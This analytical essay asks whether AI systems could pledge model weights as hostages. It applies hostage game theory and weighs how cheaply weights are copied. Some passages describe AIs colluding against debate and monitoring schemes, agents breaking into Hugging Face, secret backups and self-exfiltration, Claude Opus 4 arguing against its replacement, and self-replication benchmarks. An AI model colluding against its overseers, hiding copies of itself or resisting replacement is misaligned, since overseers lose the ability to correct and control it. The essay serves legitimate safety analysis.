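# Can AI systems pledge their weights as hostages when weights can be copied?

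## What is a hostage-style guarantee, and how could an AI give one?

A hostage, in the older sense of the word, is a person whom one side of an agreement hands over as security for its promise. Medieval rulers routinely gave and took hostages, many of them children. In 1152, during the war between King Stephen and the Empress Matilda over the English crown, Stephen besieged a castle at Newbury that the baron John Marshal was holding for Matilda. The garrison had no food, and John asked for a truce while he consulted her. Stephen did not trust John's word and would not accept a *gage* (an object left as security), so he demanded one of John's sons. John sent William, who was five or six. Stephen lifted the siege, but John filled the castle with fresh knights and archers and refused to surrender when the truce ran out. Stephen's courtiers advised hanging the boy. John replied that he did not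 care, because he still had the anvils and hammers to forge better sons.

The story comes from a verse biography of William, which Meyer (1901) edited and summarised in modern French in *L'Histoire de Guillaume le Maréchal*. On the way to the gallows, William asked the Earl of Arundel for his javelin, and the king could not go through with the hanging. William went home when the two sides made peace, and late in life he governed England as regent. Meyer found nothing about the truce or the hostage in the chronicles, which record little more than that Stephen besieged the place and took it. In *Anvils and Hammers*, the novelist Chadwick gives another reason to doubt John's famous reply. "Marshal" was also a word for a blacksmith, so the line may be a family pun that John never spoke.

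Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, thinks the hostage failed because Stephen overestimated what the boy was worth to his father. Chadwick thinks John did value his son, but was trying to gain time for Matilda's side, whose stronghold at Wallingford was next in Stephen's path. In that case, the castle mattered more to John than the boy did. In his reply, John claimed that William mattered little to him because he could replace him. This claim could help John even if it was false, because Stephen had no way to check it, and a king who half believes that the father is indifferent has less to gain from threatening the son.

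John's boast was doubtful coming from a father, since another son would not have been William, but an AI with a backup could make it truthfully. A second copy of an AI model is the same model, number for number.

### The terms

The giver hands over a hostage to the holder, who keeps it and can destroy or withhold it. A pledge is the same arrangement with a thing in place of a person. Stephen was both John's opponent in the bargain and the holder, but a third party can be the holder instead. In escrow, the third party keeps the pledged thing and returns it or declares it forfeit on conditions that both sides have agreed, as when a lawyer keeps a house buyer's money until the sale goes through.

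Friedman explains what a hostage can do that a cash deposit can't. A buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels of rice in a month's time at ten dollars a bushel. If someone else then offers rice at eight dollars, the buyer will want to back out, so the seller asks for a deposit. But the deposit gives the seller a new reason to cheat, since he could keep it and sell the rice a second time. Suppose the buyer leaves his eldest son instead. Losing the son would hurt the buyer and keeping him does nothing for the seller, so the buyer has a reason to perform and the seller has no new reason to cheat. The ideal hostage is therefore worth a great deal to the giver and nothing to the holder. (Model weights are not obviously like that, since a holder might want to run them.)

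Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, hundreds of billions or more in the largest models. Training adjusts them step by step to improve the model's performance. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved state, including the final one, is called a checkpoint. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, a draft treaty article on AI training, already proposes that states give checkpoints to an international agency on request. The agency would use them to monitor training, and no state would forfeit anything.

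A weights pledge would give a holder control over weights that the giver values, on the understanding that the holder will destroy them if the giver breaks the agreement.

### Why AIs without a common court would want this

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an inability to commit as a key reason why rational parties miss deals that would leave both better off, and lists escrow payments and legal contracts among the remedies. The usual model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff R. If both defect, each gets a smaller payoff P. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the largest payoff, and the other gets S, the smallest. Because T > R and P > S, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with P although both would prefer R.

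The temptation, T − R, is what a player gains by breaking an agreement that the other player keeps. A court can remove this temptation by awarding damages, and a hostage can remove it without a court if the giver would lose more by forfeiting the hostage than it would gain by cheating.

Two AIs that trade on behalf of companies in one country can probably rely on the companies' contracts. Hostages look more useful where no such backing exists, such as between the AI projects of rival states, or between AIs that pursue aims unknown to their developers and could hardly go to court. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) gives examples of what AIs might bargain over, including shares of computing power, legal settlements and the intended behaviour of a successor they train jointly. For simplicity, the paper assumes that every commitment the AIs make is fully credible.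 Pledging weights would be one way to try to make a commitment credible in practice.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that one either cannot back out or would be worse off for doing so. Giving a hostage is the second kind of commitment. Much of the technical work on AI commitments aims to make backing out impossible, and if that work succeeded, AIs would have little use for hostages.

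*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the permitted proof length is large enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Neither side can then gain by submitting a different program. Duclaux and colleagues mention model weights as one form such a program could take. A pledge would use the weights differently, because it relies on the giver's risk of losing them rather than on the other side's ability to inspect them. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to prove how it will act, and as of 2025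 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported no known practical application of this kind of mutual transparency.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a checker, the Airlock, that sits between an AI agent and the services it uses. The agent must attach a proof to each call showing that the call stays within its contract (in a travel-booking example, that total spending is at most 2,000), and the Airlock blocks any call whose proof fails. This suits an agent whose relevant actions all pass through the checker. A hostage might still be useful for an AI with its own data centre, which could act without going through a checker.

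### Commitment cuts both ways

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". Parties sometimes fight even though both would prefer a settlement, because neither can trust the other to honour one. AIs that could bind themselves might avoid such conflicts. But an AI that can bind itself to a promise can probably bind itself to a threat too. Ransomware extortion, for example, works better if the criminal can guarantee that victims will get their data back after paying. Another example is Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. Once triggered, it left little chance to call off the launch.

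Working weights pledges between AIs could also be bad for humans, because several safety methods rely on AIs to check one another. In debate, two models argue against each other so that a judge can spot the weaker case, and in some oversight schemes one model watches another for misbehaviour. Duclaux and colleagues treat these as Prisoner's Dilemmas in which cooperation between the models is bad for the humans. Each model would gain by reporting the other, but both do better by their own standards if neither reports than if both do. In their experiments, cooperation rose as the programs learned more about each other. A working hostage could plausibly have the same effect where the models can't inspect each other, because a model would lose something it values if it reported the other.

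Misaligned AIs might not need hostages to collude. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that sufficiently capable AIs could each work out that the others reason as they do, and so conspire without discussing it. A commenter on the post objected that AIs with random long-term goals are also misaligned with each other, and that partially aligned AIs would tend to form a coalition around humanity.

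The evidence so far is limited. Duclaux and colleagues point to the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of those agents ended their own runs to get information for others. But the agents shared a goal, so the incidents are weak evidence of how AIs would behave if each stood to gain from betraying the plan, which is when they would want a guarantee. A pledge also requires sending the weights to a holder, and human supervisors would be more likely to notice such a large file in transit than to notice two AIs reasoning alike.

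### Four things an AI could pledge

Suppose that AI A and AI B share a computing cluster. B lets A use all of it for six months, and A promises to leave it to B for the next six. After the first six months, A has already had its benefit and has an incentive to stay. To reassure B at the start, A gives a file of weights to a holder, which will delete the file if A stays and return it if A leaves. The holder needs much less power than a court because it never has to force A off the cluster. It does have to recognise a breach and be willing to act on it, whereas Stephen recognised the breach but couldn't bring himself to hang a child.

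The most literal thing to put in the file is A's own weights, but if A goes on running, the machines it runs on also contain those weights, and the holder has only a duplicate. If the holder has the only copy, then A has either stopped running or runs only on the holder's machines, and it's hard to see how it could overstay on the cluster. The loss also depends on what A wants. An AI that cares about its own continuation could lose that, while an AI whose goals concern the outside world loses only what those particular weights would have done for its goals, and another model with the same goals might do that just as well.

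A successor's weights are easier to leave with a holder than A's own, because A can keep working while they sit idle. Suppose A has been helping to train a model that will carry on its projects, and deposits the latest checkpoint. If A breaches the agreement, the holder deletes the checkpoint, and the training that went into it is lost. But A remains, and may have what it needs to start again.

A could also pledge the weights of an allied model, C. Friedman's other example of a failed hostage, from Norse myth, shows one thing that can go wrong. The wolf Fenrir lets the gods tie him up only if the god Tyr puts a hand between his teeth as a guarantee that they will free him. They don't free him, and Tyr loses the hand. All the gods got what they wanted, but only Tyr lost a hand for it. B would have to ask how much C's destruction would hurt A, and whether C has backups, which A might not know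 about.

The remaining possibility is that A pledges the only copy of another model that it values and can't rebuild, such as a predecessor or a specialised model whose training data no longer exist. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. That is evidence that old weights can matter to a company, but it doesn't show what an AI would value. Still, this comes closest to a real hostage, because A can keep running without the pledged model and cannot make another. It would be an exclusive pledge, one whose destruction leaves the giver with no copy and no adequate substitute. For the pledge to work, B has to believe that the copy is the only one.

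### What people have published

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a developed proposal for AIs to give each other their weights as hostages. Work on software agents that stake money on their conduct, or older speculation about copied minds, may contain a forerunner. No AI is known to have made such a pledge, so the idea is still a thought experiment.

Related work covers other kinds of security. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats a good reputation as collateral that an agent can put up, and names hardware as another basis for commitment (one way to use it would be to place computing hardware in escrow). In the deals that Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes, humans put up the money instead of the AI. They would pay a misaligned AI for revealing itself and helping them, with most of the money held in escrow until they can judge whether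 the AI cooperated.

The closest idea is in *Make damned sure that you keep copies of your misaligned AGI*, which suggests that people keep potentially dangerous AIs in long-term storage so that they can later reward those that cooperated. Like a pledge, this gives the AI a stake in weights that somebody else controls. But the humans store the copies on their own initiative, the incentive is a reward, and extra copies do no harm, whereas a single extra copy could ruin the guarantee in a weights pledge. *Proof of retention* discusses the related problem of how a developer that could secretly delete a retired model can prove that it still has the weights. In a weights pledge, A would have to prove the opposite to B, that it has no copy left.

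## When does a hostage bind, and what does a replacement do to it?

In the cluster example, B has to go first. It gives A six months on the machines and then depends on A to leave. Game theorists call this a Trust Game. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Raub (2009) uses it to work out when a hostage makes such a promise believable.

### The two games, move by move

B chooses whether to trust A. If B refuses, the game ends and each player gets its P. If B trusts A, A chooses whether to honour or abuse that trust. If A honours it, each player gets its R, which is better than P for both. If A abuses it, A gets T, which is better for A than R, and B gets S, which is worse for B than P. Raub calls this a one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma, since only A can cheat.

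Suppose A and B both get 0 if B keeps the cluster to itself. If B lends it and A leaves on time, A gets 20 and B gets 10. If A overstays, A gets 50 and B loses 40.

We can solve the game by starting from the last move. Once A has the cluster, staying is worth 50 to it and leaving is worth 20, so A stays. B can predict this and expects to lose 40 by lending, so it refuses. Both get 0, although A could have had 20 and B 10. This backward reasoning finds a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is its best choice at every point the game could reach. The Trust Game has only one such equilibrium, in which B refuses.

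In Raub's Hostage Game, A first decides whether to post a hostage. B sees what A did, and the two then play the Trust Game. A loses a posted hostage only if B trusts A and A abuses that trust. K is the hostage's value to A. In the simplest version, posting the hostage does not itself reduce A's payoff, and B gains nothing if A forfeits it.

Take K = 100. If A overstays, it gets 50 and loses 100, which leaves it at −50, so it prefers to leave on time and get 20. B works this out and lends the cluster. A works that out too and posts the hostage, because 20 is better than 0. More generally, A keeps its promise if R is larger than T − K, which gives Raub's condition for a binding hostage:

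K > T − R

The right-hand side is the temptation, which is 30 in this example. For its part, B tacitly threatens not to lend if A posts no hostage. The threat is credible because B would lose 40 by lending without one.

This works only if A wants it, and A does. Raub illustrates the point with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling about a kidnapper who has lost her nerve. She would free her prisoner if she could be sure he wouldn't go to the police, and he wants as much as she does to find a promise she can believe. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something she could blackmail him with, or to commit such an act in front of her.

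Losing a hostage can be serious and still be too small a loss to bind. When Tyr put his hand in the wolf Fenrir's mouth, the gods stood to lose something, but Friedman thinks Fenrir underestimated how badly they wanted to keep him tied up. In Raub's terms, K was one hand and T − R was safety from the wolf.

### Why not ask for a bigger hostage?

In the simple game, A would post a hostage worth a million as readily as one worth 31, because A never expects to lose the hostage. Raub finds this implausible. Employers sometimes make staff promise to repay training costs if they quit early, but such contracts usually cover only part of the cost.

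Raub (2004), in *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust*, gives a fuller model in which things can go wrong even when A is honest. An employee might fall ill, and the employer's investment in him would be wasted without any cheating. If A can also lose the hostage without cheating, it will not post one that is too valuable. Suppose that one time in ten a fault keeps A on the cluster past the deadline and the holder deletes the file anyway. If A loses nothing else from the fault, an honest A that posts a hostage worth 100 loses 10 on average, which is less than the 20 it gets from the deal. With a hostage worth 300 it would lose 30 on average, so it would rather have no deal. The limit in this example is 200.

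The fuller model also lets B receive the forfeited hostage. Even if the hostage keeps A honest, B can still lose its investment to an accident. B therefore needs some compensation before it will trust A when accidents are likely, but not when they are rare.

### What happened when people played

Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, derived predictions from a game-theoretic model of hostage posting and tested them in several experiments. The results supported subgame perfect equilibria as an account of what people do, and also maximin strategies, in which a player picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Keren and Raub (1993), in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, worked out when hostages should promote cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players can cheat, and tested the theory in several experiments.

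Maximin players, who consider only the worst case, could be a problem for weights pledges. If B is one, it would refuse to lend the cluster even against a binding hostage, because A might overstay out of spite or by mistake and leave B at −40. B would lend only if the forfeited hostage were worth at least 40 to it, and deleting a file gives B nothing. Maximin play is one possible reason why, across several experiments Raub reports, a hostage has a strong effect on trust and cooperation when it compensates the victim.

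*Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability* describes an experiment closer to what an AI would have to do. Players could choose how much the other player's punishment would hurt them, either by raising their vulnerability in steps that depended on what the other player did or by setting it in a single unconditional leap. The paper reports that subjects learned to cooperate only when they had one of these mechanisms. Those who aimed for cooperation made themselves more vulnerable when they could go step by step, and pairs cooperated more as a result.

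All of this evidence is about people, and we can learn little from it about a hostage that its giver can replace. *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) describes the standard two-person game, in which each player deposits a considerable sum of money and forfeits it by defecting. A player who defects loses that money and can't restore it from a backup.

### Adding a replacement

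Raub and Keren mention drinking wine from the same glass as another old custom that game theorists ought to study. A host who has poisoned the wine can't drink it without dying too, unless the host has a backup.

Raub's condition doesn't cover this case, because under it, a giver that forfeits the hostage loses all of K. The extension below is not from Raub or any other published work. It uses made-up numbers, and nobody has tested it.

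It needs two more quantities. The replacement cost, c, is what A must spend, delay included, to restore what the hostage carried. The fidelity, f, is the share of the original's value to A that the replacement preserves. Once the holder has deleted the file, A can do without it and lose K. Or it can pay c for a replacement worth fK, in which case it has lost c + (1 − f)K altogether. A will choose whichever is cheaper, so its loss L is

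L = min(K, c + (1 − f)K)

and the pledge binds only if L > T − R. If A has no way to replace the file, L is simply K and Raub's original condition returns.

In the table below, K stays at 100 and the temptation at 30. Two rows involve distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it behaves similarly.

| What A can fall back on | c | f | L | Does the pledge bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
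| Exact backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Distilled successor | 10 | 0.7 | 40 | Yes |
| Better distilled successor | 10 | 0.85 | 25 | No |
| Retrained model | 60 | 0.9 | 70 | Yes |

With an exact backup, A can overstay, gain 30, spend 1 restoring the file and end up 29 better off than if it had kept its word. Asking for a file that A values more doesn't help, because when f = 1 the term (1 − f)K disappears and L equals c for any K larger than c. Losing a file worth a million to A still leaves it only 1 worse off. John Marshal was in effect claiming that f was 1 and c was small when he spoke of his anvils and hammers. With an ordinary hostage, by contrast, a partner with doubts can ask for something the giver values more.

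A more valuable file helps if the replacement is imperfect. With the better distilled successor, L is 10 + 0.15K, which passes 30 once K is above about 133. The pledge then depends entirely on c and on the value the successor loses, and both can change during the agreement. At K = 100 and c = 10, the pledge stops binding when f, the share of value the successor preserves, reaches 0.8. If that share is 0.7 when A signs, but A has learned to preserve 0.85 by the end of its six months, the pledge binds at the start but no longer binds when A has to decide whether to leave.

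B also has to consider every replacement available to A, since A will use the one that leaves it best off. If A can either retrain the model or distil a successor, L is 40, not 70. If A also has a backup, L is 1.

Only costs that A has yet to pay will deter it from cheating. Suppose A has already distilled a smaller version of the pledged model because it wanted something cheaper to run. The 10 it spent on distillation is gone whether or not it cheats, so L is 30, which no longer exceeds the temptation. If A already had a retrained model, L would fall to 10. Retraining the model just to cheat would leave A worse off, because it would spend 60 and lose another 10 in quality for a gain of 30. B should therefore worry more about replacements that A had another reason to make.

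When both AIs can cheat, each can pledge a file. Cooperating is then the better reply to a partner that cooperates if L > T − R. But an AI may also worry that its partner will defect despite the pledge. In that case it would get S by cooperating and P − L by defecting, so cooperating is better only if L is also larger than P − S. If both AIs have the payoffs T = 50, R = 20, P = 0 and S = −40, then P − S is 40. The first distilled successor in the table doesn't meet this second condition, because its L is exactly 40, but retraining does, with an L of 70.

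### When B can't see the copy

The table assumes that B knows what A can fall back on. B would probably not know about a secret backup.

Besides binding the giver and compensating the partner, a hostage can be a signal. Raub gives the example of a newly hired professional whose employer wants to know whether he will leave. Buying a house near the job weakens his position in any later negotiation with a rival employer. Only someone who expects offers would mind, so buying the house is evidence that he will stay. Raub calls it a separating equilibrium when only the reliable type posts a hostage, and a pooling equilibrium when both types post one, so that posting reveals nothing.

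In the fuller model, a hostage can work as a signal only if posting it is less of a burden for the type that posts than for the type that doesn't. The giver bears this burden even if nobody cheats. It includes going without the hostage while someone else has it, paying a lawyer to monitor the arrangement, and the risk that the hostage never comes back.

Pledging weights is harder on an honest giver than on one with a secret backup, which is the wrong way round. A giver with no copy has to do without the model for six months, and could lose it for good if the holder is careless or dishonest. A giver with a secret backup can keep running the model and has much less to fear from the holder, so it will pledge at least as readily. If an honest giver would lose 25 by going without the model and gain only 20 from the deal, it will refuse. Only givers with backups would then offer to pledge, and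 B should take such an offer as a bad sign.

Suppose that honest givers do post a pledge. B still learns nothing from seeing one, and has to rely on how common secret backups are. Let p be the share of givers that have a backup. Givers without a backup keep their promise, because breaking it would lose them 100, and givers with a backup break theirs. If B lends, it gets 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 40 with probability p, an average of 10 − 50p. Refusing gives it 0, so lending is better only if p is below 0.2.

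The general threshold, using B's payoffs, is (R − P)/(R − S), which falls quickly as B's possible loss grows. If B stood to lose 990 instead of 40, lending would be worthwhile only if fewer than one giver in a hundred had a backup.

The value of p will probably be close to the share of givers that can make a secret copy, not the share that were dishonest to begin with. If B lends to every giver that posts, a giver with a backup ends up with 49 and a giver without one gets 20, so any self-interested AI that can make a secret copy has a reason to. Some honest givers will want a backup too. The A that refused to pledge a file worth 300 because it had a one-in-ten chance of losing it by accident could safely pledge it with a copy in reserve. So if B discovers a backup, the giver wasn't necessarily planning to cheat.

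People seem to take a voluntary pledge as a sign of good character. In one experiment, Nakayachi and Watabe showed participants a real newspaper article about an incident caused by a well-known musical instrument maker. Some participants then read that the company had voluntarily offered to accept monitoring and penalties for any future dishonesty. Others read that it had agreed to the same terms after stakeholders demanded them. The voluntary offer raised participants' view of the company's trustworthiness and the imposed one did not, although the company stood to lose the same amount either way. A further study found that posting a hostage voluntarily also affected what people did when their own interests were at stake. A giver with a secret backup could exploit this, because its offer would look just as voluntary as an honest one.

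B is less likely to be impressed by the pledge if it knows that A would lose almost nothing by forfeiting it. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* compares four ways in which states make their signals costly. One is tying one's hands, where the sender bears a cost only if it later backs down. A weights pledge ties A's hands in this sense, and an L of 1 makes that cost low. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, but Quek singles out only one, costs that the sender can later reduce, as able to do so even when they were low.

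### What if the backup might not survive?

A secret copy may be less safe than the one A handed over. A might have hidden it on rented machines that someone else could wipe, or might be unable to check on it without revealing it. If A isn't sure the copy will survive, it still risks losing the model by cheating.

Let s be the probability A assigns to its backup surviving. If A breaks its promise, it loses 1 if the backup survives and 100 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 100 − 99s. The pledge binds when this loss exceeds the temptation of 30, which is true when s is below about 0.71. If A gives its backup an even chance of surviving, its expected loss is 50.5, so the pledge still binds.

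This helps less than it seems to, because A can make more than one backup. If two copies each have an even chance of surviving, independently of each other, there is a 75% chance that at least one does. A's expected loss then drops to 25.75, and it cheats. Extra copies gain A much less if someone can search every place where A could have hidden them, because that search threatens all the copies at once.

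A's other fallbacks also matter. If A can distil the first successor in the table when its backup fails, it can lose at most 40. Its expected loss is then 40 − 39s, and the pledge stops binding once A is more than about 26% confident in the backup. Even if A doubts the backup enough to stay honest, B has to know that, and B can't easily find out how confident A is in a hidden file.

### The cost to an honest giver

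Copying can harm AIs that have no backup as well as the partners of cheats. Suppose that three givers in ten have a backup. B would lose 5 on average by lending, so it refuses all of them. The seven honest givers each lose a deal worth 20, although each had put its only copy at risk and would have kept its word. An honest giver can't solve this by telling B that it has no backup, because a cheat would say the same thing.

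Declining to pledge won't set A apart either. Gautschi points out that if A could have posted a hostage and didn't, the players are left with the ordinary Trust Game, and with complete information the outcome should be the same as if posting had never been possible. With incomplete information, B might draw a conclusion from A's choice not to pledge. If pledging were worthwhile only for reliable givers, B would trust A less for not doing it. But if cheats pledge just as readily, B learns very little from A's choice, and A is back in a game where B refuses.

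If an honest A could prove that it has no copy, A would gain 20 and B would gain 10. A giver with a backup would gain 49 by faking the proof.

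## How easily can the pledged file be duplicated?

To prove that it has no copy, A must first have none. This is hard to achieve because weights are cheap to store and developers routinely make many copies while training and running a model.

### What a copy costs

The individual numbers in a model's weights are called parameters, and developers commonly use one or two bytes to store each one. The file for a model with a trillion parameters is therefore one or two terabytes, which fits on a drive from an ordinary computer shop.

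Rounding the weights more coarsely shrinks the file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the file in about twenty minutes. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a free compressed version that, going by its name, uses about two and a half bits per parameter, which would shrink the file to roughly 0.9 terabytes. This compression loses some detail, so the fidelity would be slightly below 1, but a giver might well accept that in a backup.

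Storing a few terabytes in the cloud costs a few hundred dollars a year, and thirty years of storage with spare copies might cost $10,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for the cost of training Grok 4, a large model from xAI, is $490 million, or 49,000 times as much.

The gap between storage and training costs is smaller for models that are cheaper to train. News reports put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, at $4.6 million. At that figure, thirty years' storage would cost about 0.2% as much as training. Moonshot's chief executive said the number was not official and the true cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent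 about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released.

With a backup, A would not have to pay for any of this again. The made-up table in the last section set the cost of retraining at 60 times the cost of restoring a backup. Going by the figures in this section, the real ratio is at least in the hundreds.

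### Copies that exist before anyone pledges

Training leaves behind near-copies of the pledged file. Suppose A pledges the latest checkpoint of the successor it is helping to train, saved on day 60 of the run. If the developer saves a checkpoint every day and keeps them all, the one from day 59 is nearly as good. If the holder deletes the pledged file, A loses only one day of training.

Some training methods also put copies on strangers' machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model of 32 billion parameters with contributors around the world, who could join or leave during the run. Their machines used the current model to attempt maths and coding problems, and central machines used the attempts to improve the weights. Each contributor's machine had to download the full weights whenever it moved to a new version. It checked that its copy was exact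 by comparing the file's checksum, a short fingerprint, with the one from the central machines. The relay servers that passed the weights along kept only the last five versions to save disk space, but a contributor could have kept an old version in about 64 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter.

Stray copies did no harm in that project, because Jaghouar and colleagues published the model anyway. A developer that trains in its own data centres is more likely to know where the checkpoints are.

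Running the model creates more copies, because each machine, or group of machines working together, needs the weights in its own memory. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on whether keeping old weights benefits AIs, notes that a single conversation sometimes runs on hardware in different locations. A careful company will also keep backups at another site in case of fire or equipment failure. Outsiders are unlikely to know how many copies exist.

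An exclusive pledge is impossible for open-weight models, because developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a page on Hugging Face, lists about 220,000 downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking and 96,000 of a sister model. Some of those will be repeats, and many people will have since deleted the file, but nobody could find and erase the remaining copies. Willison reports that seven providers were offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within days of its release. If A is an open-weight model with some private training on top, pledging its weights puts only that training at risk.

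### Copies that developers keep on purpose

A can promise not to make a backup, but it can't promise that its developer has none. The developer may even have publicly promised to keep one, as Anthropic did in its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, which cover models it uses significantly internally as well as those it has released. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. But a developer can also keep weights without promising to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Haggstrom recalls that OpenAI retired the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and quickly brought it back after a public outcry.

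Anthropic later qualified its promise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave, by making an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. Anthropic also says that it will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

Haggstrom thinks Anthropic should not have made the promise. Developers often discover new capabilities in a model months after releasing it. If one of these were the ability to design biological weapons, keeping the file could be reckless, because someone might steal it or an AI might smuggle it out. Anthropic would then have to break its promise. As a compromise, a commenter on his post suggested keeping the dangerous weights offline in a high-security facility for researchers to study, perhaps with a date for permanent deletion. The exception in the constitution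 might cover Haggstrom's case, although its only example is a legal order.

Anthropic could hardly agree to an exclusive pledge of a model it has promised to preserve, because it would break that promise if the holder destroyed the only copy. A model could ask Anthropic to delete its backups, but the company says only that it will record its models' preferences, not that it will act on them. A Claude model that sent its own weights to a holder without permission would violate the constitution, which lists "self-exfiltrate" among the things to avoid. An honest AI could therefore want to make its pledge exclusive and have no way to do so.

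Whether a copy in the developer's archive spoils the pledge depends on what A values. If A cares only that its weights continue to exist somewhere, the archived copy is a perfect backup, and A loses nothing if the holder destroys the pledged file. If A cares about what the weights can do in the world, the archived copy is useful only if the developer agrees to run it. By the last section's calculation for an unreliable backup, the pledge still binds if A puts the chance that the developer will agree below about 71%. The developer might be reluctant to restart A just after learning that it broke an agreement with a rival's AI.

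Current models' statements about this are weak evidence. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) quotes an older model as being "at peace" with its retirement and hoping that its "spark" would live on in future models. An AI that really felt that way might be content with a successor, but Anthropic warns that the context of such interviews can bias the answers.

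### An AI that keeps running is a second copy

Even if A had every archive and backup wiped, the pledged file would not be the only copy of its weights while A kept running, because the machines running A also contain them. After a forfeit, A could save the weights from those machines' memory to a new file, without having hidden a copy beforehand.

Unless A stops working, it can avoid this operating-copy problem only by running solely on the holder's machines. If A runs as thousands of simultaneous instances, all of them would have to move there. A could still do some kinds of work from those machines, and could still break some kinds of promise, such as a promise to keep B's secrets. If it did, the holder could switch it off and erase it. But this arrangement gives the holder much more than a hostage, because the holder can also watch what A does and switch it off before any breach.

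On one view, a second copy would not save A. *Model weight preservation*, borrowing from the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes the model from the particular hardware that runs it and from the "threads" of processing that make up individual conversations. It compares keeping a model's weights to keeping a dead person's DNA. Future people with the same genes might live happily, but the dead person would not be one of them. The comparison is imperfect, as the essay acknowledges, because weights, unlike DNA, encode psychology.

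An AI that identified with one piece of hardware could lose something if that machine were destroyed, even if a perfect copy ran on another machine. In the terms of the last section, f would be below 1 for that AI even though the two files were identical. A would then have to pledge the machine instead of the file. However, B would have to rely on A's own account of what it identifies with, and A has every reason to exaggerate how much it would lose. John Marshal had the opposite incentive, to understate his loss, when he claimed that he could replace his son.

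The other kinds of pledge avoid the problem to different degrees:

| Pledged weights | Must they keep running? | Other copies B should expect |
|---|---|---|
| A's own | Yes, if A is to go on working | A's own machines; the developer's backups |
| A successor's checkpoint | No, but its training has to pause | Earlier checkpoints; the machines that trained it |
| An ally's | Yes, if the ally is to go on working | The ally's machines; backups A may not know about |
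| A retired or specialised model's | No | Old archives; anyone who still uses it |

Pausing the successor's training matters because otherwise the training machines would produce a better version while the holder kept an old one. A could lose a lot from a six-month pause, and an honest A would have to count that loss as part of what it gives up by pledging.

The retired model is still the best candidate, but some retired models remain in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but continues to offer it to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. A would do better to pledge an obscure model that few people ever used, provided A values it. However, such a model is less likely to have a good record of where its copies went, which makes it harder for B to check.

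### A file on a disk does nothing by itself

A hidden copy is useful to A only if it can be run, which takes suitable hardware, electricity and somebody to start the program. The file for Kimi K3 fits on a drive that costs a few hundred dollars, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page for Dell customers lists a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the compatible machine. Similarly, Anthropic describes preserving weights as low-cost, but says it can't keep every old model available to the public because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

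This limit matters most where A pledges its own weights and runs only on the holder's machines. If the holder erases A there, no running copy of A is left to start the backup, so an ally, a willing developer or some arrangement made beforehand would have to start it. With the other three kinds of pledge, A survives the forfeit and can start the backup itself. In the cluster example, A would also have somewhere to run the backup, because A breaks its promise by keeping the cluster.

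B might therefore get some reassurance from monitoring hardware instead of files. If every machine that could run the model were accounted for, A could not use a hidden copy until one of them became available. But A might be willing to wait, and a file can be stored for years.

### Can AIs copy themselves?

Several groups have tested whether an AI could copy itself to another machine and start the copy without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills this would take with a benchmark called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for five leading models from the third quarter of 2025 and concludes that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments.

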